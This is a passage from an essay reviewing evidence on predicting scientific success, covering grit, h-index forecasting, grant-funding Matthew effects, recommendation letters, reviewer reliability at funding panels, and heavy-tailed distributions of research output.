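| Weekly hours worked in mid-thirties | 56.5 | 49.4 | 0.77 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 0.50 |
| Weekly hours they would work in an ideal job | 57.9 | 53.2 | 0.47 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 0.53 |
| Days of holiday a year in mid-thirties | 13.3 | 16.2 | −0.32 | 14.2 | 16.0 | −0.18 |

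Female leaders and the other women did not differ significantly in leisure or holidays, but the leaders spent more time on research and study in graduate school, 58.4 hours a week compared with 51.2 (d = 0.42). Male leaders and the other men did not differ significantly in research and study hours.

McCabe and colleagues conclude that data from people's mid-twenties can predict who will become a leader. These predictions are only modestly accurate, like those from most predictors of research success. For example, on a trait where male leaders averaged 0.30 standard deviations higher, about 31% of the men in the top half would become leaders, compared with 22% in the bottom half, assuming the trait follows a bell curve.

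Combining many questions separates leaders from others only modestly. McCabe and colleagues weighted all 44 work preferences to separate male and female leaders and non-leaders as well as possible. The dimension that mainly distinguished leaders from the others had a correlation of 0.31 with group membership. This is probably an overestimate, because weights fitted to one sample usually do worse in another. The study also compared leaders and others on about 130 scales and questions for each sex, so about six comparisons per sex would reach significance by chance. The researchers acknowledge this problem and rely on the overall pattern rather than on any single difference.

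### Whether persistence causes success

The largest difference in the table is in hours worked, but it is also the hardest to interpret. By their mid-thirties, many future leaders probably already had academic posts that demanded long hours, while some of the others had left science for jobs with shorter hours. Hours at that age therefore reflect early success as well as the drive that might have caused it, and no admissions committee could have known them. The figures from graduate school are a fairer test, and the differences there are smaller.

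Working hours also depend on circumstances. Men and women spent similar amounts of time on research in graduate school, but by their mid-thirties men were working longer hours. Children may partly explain this change, although in 1992 the women had been more likely than the men to say they might want to work part-time for a period. McCabe and colleagues deliberately left out obstacles such as family illness, so their data can't separate what people wanted to do from what they were able to do.

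If students answer questions about their personality at 24, a prize won at 45 can't affect their answers, but earlier successes still can. A student whose first experiments worked has good reason to feel confident, and she may also be more able than her GRE scores show. Her confidence would then predict her career success even if it didn't contribute to it. Cause and effect are also uncertain for grit. Schmidt and colleagues note that grit may help people get further in education, while universities may in turn demand and foster grit.

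Studies that recruit only working scientists also miss the people who gave up. Suppose talent and persistence are unrelated among new doctoral students, and the half with the highest total of the two stay in science. Among those who stay, collider bias will produce a correlation of −0.47 between talent and persistence, so a study of them would underestimate how much persistence matters. McCabe and colleagues kept people who left science in the comparison, but all of their participants had already got into a leading programme.

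The most direct way to test whether persistence makes students do better would be an experiment that made some of them more persistent, but Credé sees no sign that anyone can reliably increase grit. Roberts and colleagues call for studies that examine personality and environment together, which would at least show whether persistent students do better than others in the same laboratory.

### Hours, papers and quality

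McCabe and colleagues did not report how hours related to the number or quality of each person's papers. Longer hours should produce more papers, other things being equal, and the effect could be larger than the difference in total hours. Male leaders worked 14% longer than other men in their mid-thirties, but if both groups had spent 30 hours a week on teaching and administration, the leaders would have had 37% more time left for research (26.5 hours compared with 19.4). On the other hand, scientists may get little done in the extra hours if they are tired.

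There is less reason to expect longer hours to improve the average paper. A scientist can use extra time to run another control experiment or do a more careful analysis, but can also use it to write another minor paper. In Frederiksen and Ward's tests, candidates with slightly more time wrote more hypotheses, but the average quality was the same. Research may work the same way. If important papers are a roughly constant share of all papers, a scientist who works longer will still produce a larger number of important ones.

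To separate the effects, researchers could follow scientists through workload changes they did not choose, such as a new teaching requirement. If a heavier load cut the number of papers but left citations per paper unchanged, the lost hours mainly affected quantity. Comparing each scientist with herself would also remove stable differences in talent and personality, which comparing scientists who work different amounts can't do.

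## Early publications as a forecast of later work

If a good test for a job is a sample of the work, the best evidence of how well someone will do research may be the research they have already done. A publication record covers years of real projects, including the months of failure that a short trial leaves out. But papers also reflect the researcher's supervisor, laboratory and luck. Most doctoral applicants have few papers or none, so the evidence mainly concerns later decisions, such as faculty appointments.

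### Papers before the doctorate

In 2013, four environmental researchers tested this idea on 182 biologists and environmental scientists who had finished their doctorates before 2000 and worked at universities on four continents. They compared five predictors of how many refereed papers each person published in the ten years after the doctorate, a number that ranged from 0 to 87. The predictors were the number of papers by the year of the doctorate, the date of the first paper, the rank of the university that awarded the doctorate, gender, and whether English was the person's first language.

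Early papers were the best predictor, but not a strong one. On their own they explained 8.4% of the deviance (a measure used in place of variance when the outcome is a skewed count), roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.29. Adding language raised the figure to 13.2%, and adding gender raised it to 15.2%. Native English speakers and men published somewhat more. University rank then added only 0.1 percentage points.

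The forecast was much better with a longer record. Papers published up to three years after the doctorate explained 29% of the deviance in papers published in years four to ten, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.54. A longer record is less noisy, and some of the papers from year four were probably already under way in year three. Even the weaker correlation of 0.29 is well above the uncorrected correlations between GRE scores and research output, although the GRE studies covered different people and measured output differently.

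The sample included only people with long-term academic posts, so the study can't show whether early papers predict who stays in science. This selection may also have hidden some of the benefit of a prestigious university, because graduates of obscure ones probably needed unusual strengths to get a faculty job. Bruna (2014) objected that the researchers had not reported where the 182 people worked, what kinds of institution these were, or how their positions were structured. This matters because someone who teaches four courses a term will publish less than an equally able colleague who teaches one.

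### Forecasting the h-index

In *Predicting scientific success*, Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012) presented a formula for predicting a scientist's future h-index, a measure that combines counts of papers and citations. They started with 34,800 neuroscientists and kept about 3,000 who had published their first paper 5 to 12 years earlier and had at least four papers with at least four citations each (Singer, 2012, *Crystal ball*). This excluded beginners and people with very weak records.

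The formula used five numbers: current h-index, number of papers, years since the first paper, number of different journals published in, and number of papers in five leading journals. According to *Predicting h-index*, it explained 92% of the variance in the h-index one year ahead, 67% five years ahead and 48% ten years ahead. Acuna and colleagues found this encouraging, writing that "the future is not so random".

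Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's press release *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) called the formula more than twice as accurate as the h-index. Singer's figures for five years ahead show a smaller improvement. The current h-index alone explained about half of the variance, and adding the other four numbers raised that to about two thirds.

### Why a running total predicts itself

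A scientist's h-index and total numbers of papers and citations can't fall, so their past values predict their later values even when new work is unpredictable. Suppose four scientists each toss a coin every year for two years to decide whether to publish two papers or none, and all four possible sequences occur. The two who publish in the first year average three papers by the end of the second, and the other two average one, even though first-year output doesn't predict second-year output.

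| Scientist | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 2 | Total after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The number of papers published in the first year does not correlate with the number published in the second. But it correlates at 0.71 with the two-year total, because that total includes the first year's papers. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the first year explained half of the variance in success.

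Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, worked out the general case. Suppose that every scientist's h-index grows each year by a random amount, independent of earlier years and with the same average and variance for everyone. After t years the total has t times the variance of one year's growth, and after a further d years it has t + d times that variance. The two totals share only the first t years of growth, so their covariance (the average product of their distances from the mean) is also t times the variance of one year's growth. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

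r = t / √(t(t + d)) = √(t/(t + d))

The variance explained is therefore t/(t + d). The table compares this with the results for the neuroscientists.

| Years ahead | Formula for neuroscientists | Pure chance, 10 years into a career | Pure chance, 3 years into a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 91% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| 10 | 48% | 50% | 23% |

The close match is partly a coincidence, since the neuroscientists were at different career stages and surely differed in ability. But it shows that a formula could produce these figures without information about who would later do better work.

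Penner and colleagues checked the argument with artificial careers. In one version, they built each career from yearly increases drawn at random from those of real physicists, and the variance explained was even higher than for real careers. In another, they shuffled all the papers published in the same year among the researchers, and the current h-index still seemed to predict the future one. The second version is weaker evidence because each researcher kept the same number of papers per year, so some of the apparent predictability could come from real and lasting differences in output.

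In Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013), Raj Kumar Pan, one of the critics, compared the problem to predicting a child's height. Next year's height will be close to this year's, even if one predicts the growth badly. Acuna replied that the formula still did better than the h-index alone, which committees were already using. That is a fair defence of the formula as an improvement, but it doesn't justify using the 67% to measure how well it predicts change. The psychologist Miguel García-Pérez told Nature that one could do just as well by assuming that researchers would keep publishing and being cited at their recent rate.

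### New work and young scientists

Combining people of different career ages also makes a formula look more useful than it is. A scientist who has published for twelve years usually has a higher h-index than one who has published for three, and will probably still have a higher one five years later. Predicting this raises a formula's measured accuracy but doesn't help a committee choose between two people at the same stage. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (Penner, Petersen and colleagues, 2013) applied the five-number formula to 100 assistant professors of physics and found that much of its accuracy came from mixing career ages. The formula was generally poor at predicting the future h-index of people who were one to three years past their first paper.

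The h-index can also rise without any new work, because old papers keep collecting citations. A department that hires someone wants her next papers, so the forecast should predict how those will do. In their larger study of 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians, Penner and colleagues divided careers into five-year periods and counted only the citations that papers received in the period when they were published. Among prominent physicists, earlier and later periods were correlated, but not strongly. The correlation was slightly lower between the first two periods than between the second and third, and much lower among younger researchers.

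They treated the results for prominent scientists as an upper limit on how predictable careers are. The true limit could be higher, because the group was chosen for its eventual success, and this range restriction may have weakened the correlations.

*Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) studied about 150,000 careers and separated citations to existing papers from citations to later ones. Ten indicators, including the h-index and citations per paper, predicted future citations to existing papers quite well. A scientist's current annual citations explained 80% of the variance in the next year's citations to those papers. But all ten indicators together explained very little of the variance in citations to papers not yet written. Some of these predictions covered only a paper's first year or two, when citation counts are small and noisy, but forecasts ten years ahead were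 also weak.

*Future publication success in science is better predicted by traditional measures* (2012) reports that past productivity and the citation rate of the average paper together explained about 60% of the variance in later publication success. Rates predicted later success better than running totals did, so someone with 20 papers in five years is probably a better prospect than someone with 30 papers in fifteen years.

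Predicting prizes avoids the problem of a running total, such as the h-index, predicting itself. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* compared rankings by h-index with rankings by awards five years later, and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 for 2004 and 0.24 for 2014. Ignoring ties, the h-index put 66% of pairs of scientists in the right order in 2004 and 62% in 2014, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation for a version of the h-index that shares credit among co-authors fell less, from 0.36 to 0.33, so the growth of large author lists may explain some of the decline.

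More elaborate statistical methods don't solve the problem if they predict the same cumulative totals. *Can co-authorship networks be used to predict author research impact?* describes a neural network trained on the co-authorships of researchers who study a disease of the spinal cord. The researchers tested it on 109 authors who were not in its training data. Its predicted h-indexes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true ones, but half of the predictions were wrong by more than 38.6%. Testing on new scientists is good practice, but the h-index includes their old papers, so the result doesn't show how accurately the network predicts the impact of new ones.

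### Grants just above and below the line

Early success may bring money and jobs that make later success easier, which is called the Matthew effect. A correlation between early and later papers therefore doesn't show that early papers reflect ability. To separate ability from advantage, researchers need to compare scientists who were equally good but had different luck.

Grant competitions can help show whether winning a grant affects a scientist's later career. The Dutch national research funder interviews young scientists, ranks them by score and sets a cutoff below which nobody gets a grant, according to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. Applicants far above the cutoff are probably better than those far below it. But reviewers' scores are noisy, so an applicant just above the cutoff could easily have fallen just below it with different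 reviewers. If applicants just above and just below the cutoff later diverge, the grant itself is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied it to recent PhDs in this programme. Winners just above the line accumulated more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as applicants just below it. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) adds that narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were 50% more likely than narrow losers to be professors by the start of 2018. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains that the winners had more resources to put into further applications and that many losers stopped competing.

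An early grant on a CV therefore predicts later grants even when it reflects little difference in ability. A funder that treats past grants as evidence of merit will give more money to people who were lucky the first time, and their records will then seem to confirm its judgment. One reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication study, called its evidence that the Matthew effect extends to other settings "very strong and convincing".

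### Near misses who stayed

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decision, the groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier papers and citations.

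Among those who kept applying to the NIH, the near-miss group and the winners published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near-miss group's advantage continued in the second five years.

The two studies measured different things, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Bol and colleagues counted money and professorships, while Wang and colleagues counted citations to the papers of people who stayed. The American winners also received about $290,000 more per person over the first five years, although this gap disappeared in the next five. Wang and colleagues estimated that a narrow miss added a 12.6% chance of leaving the NIH system for good.

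These departures make the citation result hard to interpret. Suppose five scientists would have hit rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, an average of 15%. If the weakest leaves after a rejection, the average of the remaining four rises to 17.5%, although nobody has improved.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed winners with the fewest hits, starting with those who had the most papers, which made the remaining winners look better. The near-miss group's odds of a hit were still 1.17 times those of the remaining winners.

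A rough calculation also suggests that departures can't explain the whole difference. Losing weak members can raise a group's average but not its total. If each group started with 100 people, 12 near misses left and wrote nothing, and everyone else wrote ten papers, then at the observed rates the winners would produce 133 hits and the remaining 88 near misses about 142.

The gap between 133 and 142 is small, though, and the estimates that best support a causal effect are uncertain. In the regression discontinuity analysis, a near miss raised the chance of a hit by 6.1% and average citations by 34%, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.046, both just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The rejection may have made some people work harder or choose better problems, but it is safer to conclude that narrowly losing a grant didn't make the survivors' papers worse.

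Evidence from Britain is consistent with this. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that people who won early medical research grants later received more research income than those who didn't, but their other academic outputs did not differ overall. Women who won grants did gain more citations and influence than women who didn't, so the effect of a grant may depend on who receives it.

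A committee comparing an applicant who narrowly won a grant with one who narrowly missed it should therefore give little weight to the grant. It will learn more by comparing the papers each has written since with those of people at the same career stage, and by asking how much money and help each had.

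## Ratings by mentors, referees and funding panels

Most doctoral applicants have published nothing, but many have worked for months in a laboratory. The person who ran it has seen how they plan an experiment and what they do when it fails. If those observations are more informative than a test score, recommendation letters should predict research performance better than the GRE.

### The North Carolina students

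Hall, O'Connell and Cook checked this in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, using all 280 students who entered the University of North Carolina's biomedical doctoral programme from 2008 to 2010. Each applicant had three letters, typically from former research supervisors. The letter writers also rated applicants on a five-point scale, from 1 ("exceptional") to 5 ("below average").

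The researchers then counted papers up to July 2016 and sorted the students into four groups. Fifty had at least three first-author papers, 151 had one or two, 41 had been only middle authors, and 38 had no papers. The table shows whether the groups differed on each part of the application.

| Part of the application | Students | p-value for differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRE quantitative | 280 | 0.33 |
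| GRE verbal | 280 | 0.62 |
| GRE writing | 280 | 0.85 |
| Undergraduate grades | 280 | 0.76 |
| Months of research experience | 280 | 0.99 |
| Faculty interviews | 142 | 0.35 |
| Letter writers' ratings | 251 | 0.006 |

The most productive students had an average rating of 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who were only middle authors (lower is better). A gap of that size would result if one of the three referees had chosen the next word up. The students with no papers averaged 1.82, which was not significantly different from the most productive group and, oddly, was better than the middle authors' average.

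The 78 students with the best ratings later averaged 1.92 first-author papers, while the 100 with the weakest averaged about 1.14. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between ratings and papers. The ratings therefore predicted about as well as the GRE subject tests and left about 96% of the variance unexplained.

Hall and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons between groups of students, but not for testing seven parts of the application. Multiplying the p-value of 0.006 by seven gives 0.04, still just below the usual 0.05 threshold. They also tested the same seven parts against degree completion and time to the degree, where the letter ratings were not significant (p = 0.10). Counting all 14 tests raises the adjusted p-value to 0.08.

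Range restriction probably had the opposite effect, making the letters look less predictive than they were. The programme enrolled about 85 of its roughly 1,300 applicants a year, after committees had read the letters, so the average enrolled student was rated between "exceptional" and "outstanding".

The study doesn't show that letters are better than interviews. With only 142 students, it had about a one in three chance of missing a correlation of 0.2 between interview scores and papers. Still, each student had only about five half-hour interviews, which is a small sample of anyone's behaviour.

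The GRE results agree with those of Moneta-Koehler and colleagues at Vanderbilt. The result for research experience conflicts with an earlier study of 52 students at the University of California, San Francisco. The letter result most needs replicating, because it comes from one programme and the difference was modest.

### Letters in other programmes

*A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) pooled earlier research on these letters. The letters generally had weak positive correlations with outcomes including grades, performance ratings, research output and degree completion. Adding them to the other predictors improved predictions mainly for degree completion, which depends heavily on motivation.

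A correlation of about 0.2 in North Carolina is consistent with this. But NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that the evidence is limited. The largest analysis drew on 16 studies, and most drew on five or six. The letters added little even to predictions of completion.

A supervisor can plausibly see things that an exam doesn't measure, such as how a student responds to repeated failed experiments. Hall and colleagues speculate that referees reserve the top rating for students who stay focused and optimistic through such setbacks. That would also explain why letters help to predict who finishes.

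Applicants choose referees who like them, and people with nothing good to say may decline to write, so almost all letters are positive and most of the information is in the exceptions. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) found that very few features of a letter predicted performance. Students whom a referee called "the best" among their peers were more likely to enter an honour society, and those whose letters contained a comment that wasn't positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class.

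NeoAcademic warns that the content of a recommendation letter may depend more on the writer's personality than on the applicant's ability. One professor may write "outstanding" where another would write "very good", and a committee that sees only one letter from a professor can't tell how generous that professor is. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, found that in admissions to economics doctorates, referees who wrote several letters were both more influential and more informative than those who wrote one. A committee can compare such a referee's letters with each other. But an equally good student from a small college may not know anyone who writes to that committee regularly.

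Replacing test scores with opinions doesn't necessarily make admissions fairer. *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (2022) notes that human readers have their own biases, and that giving them more discretion may help applicants from advantaged backgrounds.

### Scores for research plans

Funding panels judge the proposed project as well as the applicant. At the NIH, about three scientists score each application, and a larger panel then discusses the more promising ones. The final score is a percentile rank, and lower is better.

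In 2015, two economists published an analysis of 137,215 research grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and university. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Reviewers therefore seem to learn something from the research plan itself, because scores that only rewarded impressive CVs would have shown little or no relationship with these outcomes after the controls.

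*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores between zero, the best possible, and 20, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants that scored zero, 17% produced no citations.

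Fang and colleagues also calculate that if only half of these grants could be funded, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance. But the average scores they report, 9.2 for the more cited half and 9.9 for the less cited half, are so close that the chance should be about 53%.

The two analyses have nearly the same numbers, though their conclusions sound contradictory. In the full set, grants averaged 291 citations with a standard deviation of 574. Before any controls, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations. That is about 54 citations, or 0.09 standard deviations, so the correlation was about 0.09, as it was in the reanalysis. A difference of 15% or 20% between averages can matter to a funder with thousands of grants, even though scores predict very little about any single grant.

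The economists found that scores predicted best at the very top, and Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but can't rank those in between, where the cutoff for funding usually falls. It adds that the top 2% may owe some of their citations to the Matthew effect. The economists' controls for past success make that less likely but can't rule it out. Neither the economists nor Fang and colleagues included rejected applications, so they didn't directly measure how well panels reject bad plans.

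### Agreement among reviewers

A panel can't rank proposals accurately if its members' scores are mostly noise. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a close imitation of the NIH process. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but some needed to see more weaknesses than others before lowering a score.

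However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, on the first or second attempt. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that reliability estimated from such a narrow group is bound to be low. The confidence interval for the estimate of zero also reached 0.14. When they analysed the full range of applications to the NIH and to a second organisation, the reliability was above 0.6.

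The table shows the reliability of a single review in several studies. Most figures come from a list that Erosheva and colleagues compiled. The Norwegian ones come from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed reviews from four funders. The figure for the 48 NIH proposals follows from the results of *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), in which 412 reviewers read proposals that had all eventually won funding.

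| Funder | Proposals | Which proposals | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | full range | 0.18–0.37 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | full range | 0.26 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | nearly full range | 0.18–0.29 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | top 78% | 0.15–0.17 |
| NIH (412 reviewers) | 48 | all eventually funded | 0.08 |
| NIH (43 reviewers) | 25 | all funded | 0.00–0.08 |

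A panel can separate weak proposals from strong ones and still fail to rank the strong ones, because reliability is lower when proposals are closer in quality. If true quality has a variance of 1 across all proposals, and the average of three reviews adds random error with a variance of 0.67, the reliability is 1/1.67, or 0.6. Among the best fifth of proposals, true quality has a variance of only about 0.22, but the error variance is still 0.67. The reliability falls to 0.22/0.89, or about 0.25, which is close to the 0.2 that Forscher and colleagues estimated for three reviewers.

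With the same numbers, a proposal from the best fifth would outscore one from the worst fifth about 98% of the time. But if both came from the best fifth, the better one would score higher only about 65% of the time. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar contrast. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application should be funded for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap is expected, because reviewers give few applications a fundable score.

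Unreliable scores also lead funders to choose some of the wrong proposals. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) derives a lower bound on the rate of these false positives. In the example above, a funder that supported the top fifth of proposals by score would give nearly 40% of its grants to proposals outside the true top fifth.

Fang and colleagues therefore suggest drawing lots among the top 20%. This would save reviewers' time but give up a small advantage. In their data, each percentile point of better score was associated with about 10 more citations, so funding the better-scored half of that group would bring roughly 50 more citations per grant than a lottery. Some of that advantage may be spurious, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

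### Judgment against a formula

A committee can combine grades, test scores and letter ratings by reading everything and forming an overall impression, or by putting the numbers into a fixed formula. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1950s, and NeoAcademic concludes from the evidence that there is basically no good reason to combine information by impression.

An advantage of a formula over a human rater is that it gives identical files identical scores. Suppose letters and a subject test each correlate at 0.2 with research output and are unrelated to each other. The best formula for combining them then has a validity of 0.28. Suppose a professor also gives both the right weight on average, but her scores for the same files on two different days would correlate at only 0.5. Her validity is 0.28 × √0.5, or 0.20, which is the same as using the letters or the test alone.

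People can still notice things that no formula includes. The economists' analysis of NIH grants is evidence of this, since reviewers' scores predicted citations beyond what the applicants' records did. A committee can combine expert opinion with a formula. NeoAcademic recommends scoring each letter, for example from 1 to 10, and averaging that score with the other measures. This keeps what the reader noticed and prevents one charming sentence from outweighing everything else. Hall and colleagues recommend "holistic" review but want each part of the application to have an appropriate weight, which is easier to guarantee with a formula. A formula also makes the weights visible, though it won't remove bias from the ratings that go into it.

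### When more judges help

Averaging several judges helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If one judge's score has a validity of v, and any two judges' scores correlate at r, the average of k judges has a validity of

v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Averaging judges' scores improves validity because it cancels some of their separate errors without weakening the part related to success. Suppose each judge's scores correlate 0.10 with success (v) and any two judges' scores correlate 0.25 with each other (r). The average of three judges' scores then has a validity of 0.14 and the average of twelve has 0.18, but no number of judges can exceed 0.20. The limit exists because averaging does not remove errors the judges share, such as any common preference for famous universities.

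Hesselberg and colleagues found that the three to five reviews an application typically received had a combined reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Raising that to 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, by averaging more reviews would take 8 to about 14 reviewers. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement was about particular applications. Reviews by subject experts showed somewhat more disagreement than other reviews, perhaps because experts notice more to argue about.

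Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. Carnes and Pier (2017) report in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards. But agreement between different panels was −0.05, so each panel had apparently converged on its own view. In the example above, if r rose to 0.67 and each judge were no more accurate than before, three judges would have a validity of only 0.11. It is safer to collect independent scores first and keep them, even if the panel then meets.

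The low reliability of panel ratings also limits what we can learn by comparing other assessors with a panel. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about citation measures and language models. Even a perfect judge of proposals would often disagree with an unreliable panel, so a model that doesn't fully agree with reviewers may be a worse judge than they are or a better one.

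## Unequal output, quantity and chance

A few scientists write a large share of all papers and receive an even larger share of the citations. Forecasts of research success therefore have to account for extremes as well as averages, and also for luck, because even excellent scientists can rarely tell in advance which of their papers will matter.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in an index of chemistry abstracts and 1,325 physicists in a history of physics. In both lists, the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², a rule now known as Lotka's law. The table shows what the rule implies for a field where 10,000 people have written exactly one paper.

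| Papers per author | Number of authors | Papers they wrote in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases account for a large share of the total. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, about 61% of authors write only one, while the 6% who write ten or more produce 45% of all papers. The calculation needs some upper limit because under a pure 1/n² rule the average number of papers per author would be infinite. The exact slope varies between fields. Lotka's counts also left out everyone who trained as a scientist but never published.

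Scores on most ability tests roughly follow a bell curve, which has no such long tail. If ability explains the inequality in output, something must turn moderate differences in ability into very large differences in output.

### Abilities that multiply

The physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed an explanation for unequal output in 1957 after studying the papers and patents of staff at research laboratories. He suggested that to publish, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal wants. If output is the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

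The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many separate influences tends to follow a bell curve. Shockley's model therefore predicts that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. This means output is log-normal, with a small number of people producing far more than most. He found roughly this pattern in the laboratories he studied.

Output is much more unequal if the abilities are positively correlated. Suppose a person one standard deviation above the median on any ability is 35% better at it than the median person. About one person in 15,000 will then produce at least 26 times the median if the eight abilities are unrelated, compared with about one in 28 if every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5.

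Shockley did not measure the eight abilities, so his evidence was the shape of the distribution. Other processes can produce a similar shape.

### Success that brings more success

Cumulative advantage, the process behind the Matthew effect, could make output very unequal even if everyone had the same ability. Suppose two equally good scientists have written one paper each, and each scientist's chance of writing the next paper equals their share of the papers so far. When they have written 100 papers in total, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. About half the time, one of them will have at least three times as many papers as the other.

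Researchers can't separate the two explanations from paper counts at a single point in time. Even the shape of the tail is hard to determine. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law such as Lotka's is a straight line, while a log-normal distribution is a parabola. Simkin (2021) points out in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that the parabola will always fit better because it has an extra parameter.

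Studies of what happens after a stroke of luck are more useful. Bol and colleagues compared narrow winners and losers in a Dutch grant competition and found that winning led to more later funding. But reputation may have less effect on citations. *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013) reports that, in the long run, an author's reputation has almost no effect on how quickly already highly cited papers gain citations.

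Another approach is to compare works from different points in a career. A stable ability should make all of a person's works somewhat alike in impact, however far apart they are, while the boost from one success should fade. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, applied this idea to people who publish open-source software. They measured a work's impact by how many other software packages came to depend on it. They then calculated the correlation r(k) between works k positions apart in the same career, and fitted

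r(k) = A + Bdᵏ

Here A is the stable part, and d is a number below 1, so the second part shrinks as the gap k grows.

In the main analysis, the stable part was only about a fifth of the total, A + B, and the rest was fading momentum. The data had a gap between January 2020 and August 2022 that was filled by interpolation, which can make impact look smoother than it was. Without the careers that depended on those years, the stable share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. The method is promising, but the size of the stable share is still unsettled, even with about 14,000 careers in each half.

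### Star performers in other jobs

O'Boyle and Aguinis argued in *The Best and the Rest* (2012) that extreme inequality is normal in most kinds of work. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 94% of the samples, a Pareto distribution (a power law) fitted the data better than a bell curve. If they are right, a few stars produce much of the value in many jobs, and psychologists who assume a bell curve underestimate the value of finding them.

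Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that the choice of measures explains much of this pattern. To measure researchers' output, O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted papers in leading journals, which are rare successes, and had no data on researchers with none. Such counts can be very uneven even if all researchers are identical. Suppose they publish an average of half a paper each in those journals over ten years, with chance deciding who gets one. Among those with at least one paper, 77% will have exactly one, 19% two and 4% more.

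But chance alone doesn't produce a tail as long as Lotka's. In this example, almost nobody would reach ten papers. So the criticism is strongest against the claim about work in general, where a fuller measure of performance might look much more like a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis had also compared only two distributions. In 2017, Aguinis and two other colleagues compared more and found that most samples fitted distributions with thinner tails than Pareto's.

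### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a scientist's number of important papers is on average proportional to the number of papers written. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (2022) gives this equal-odds rule as

H = ρT + u

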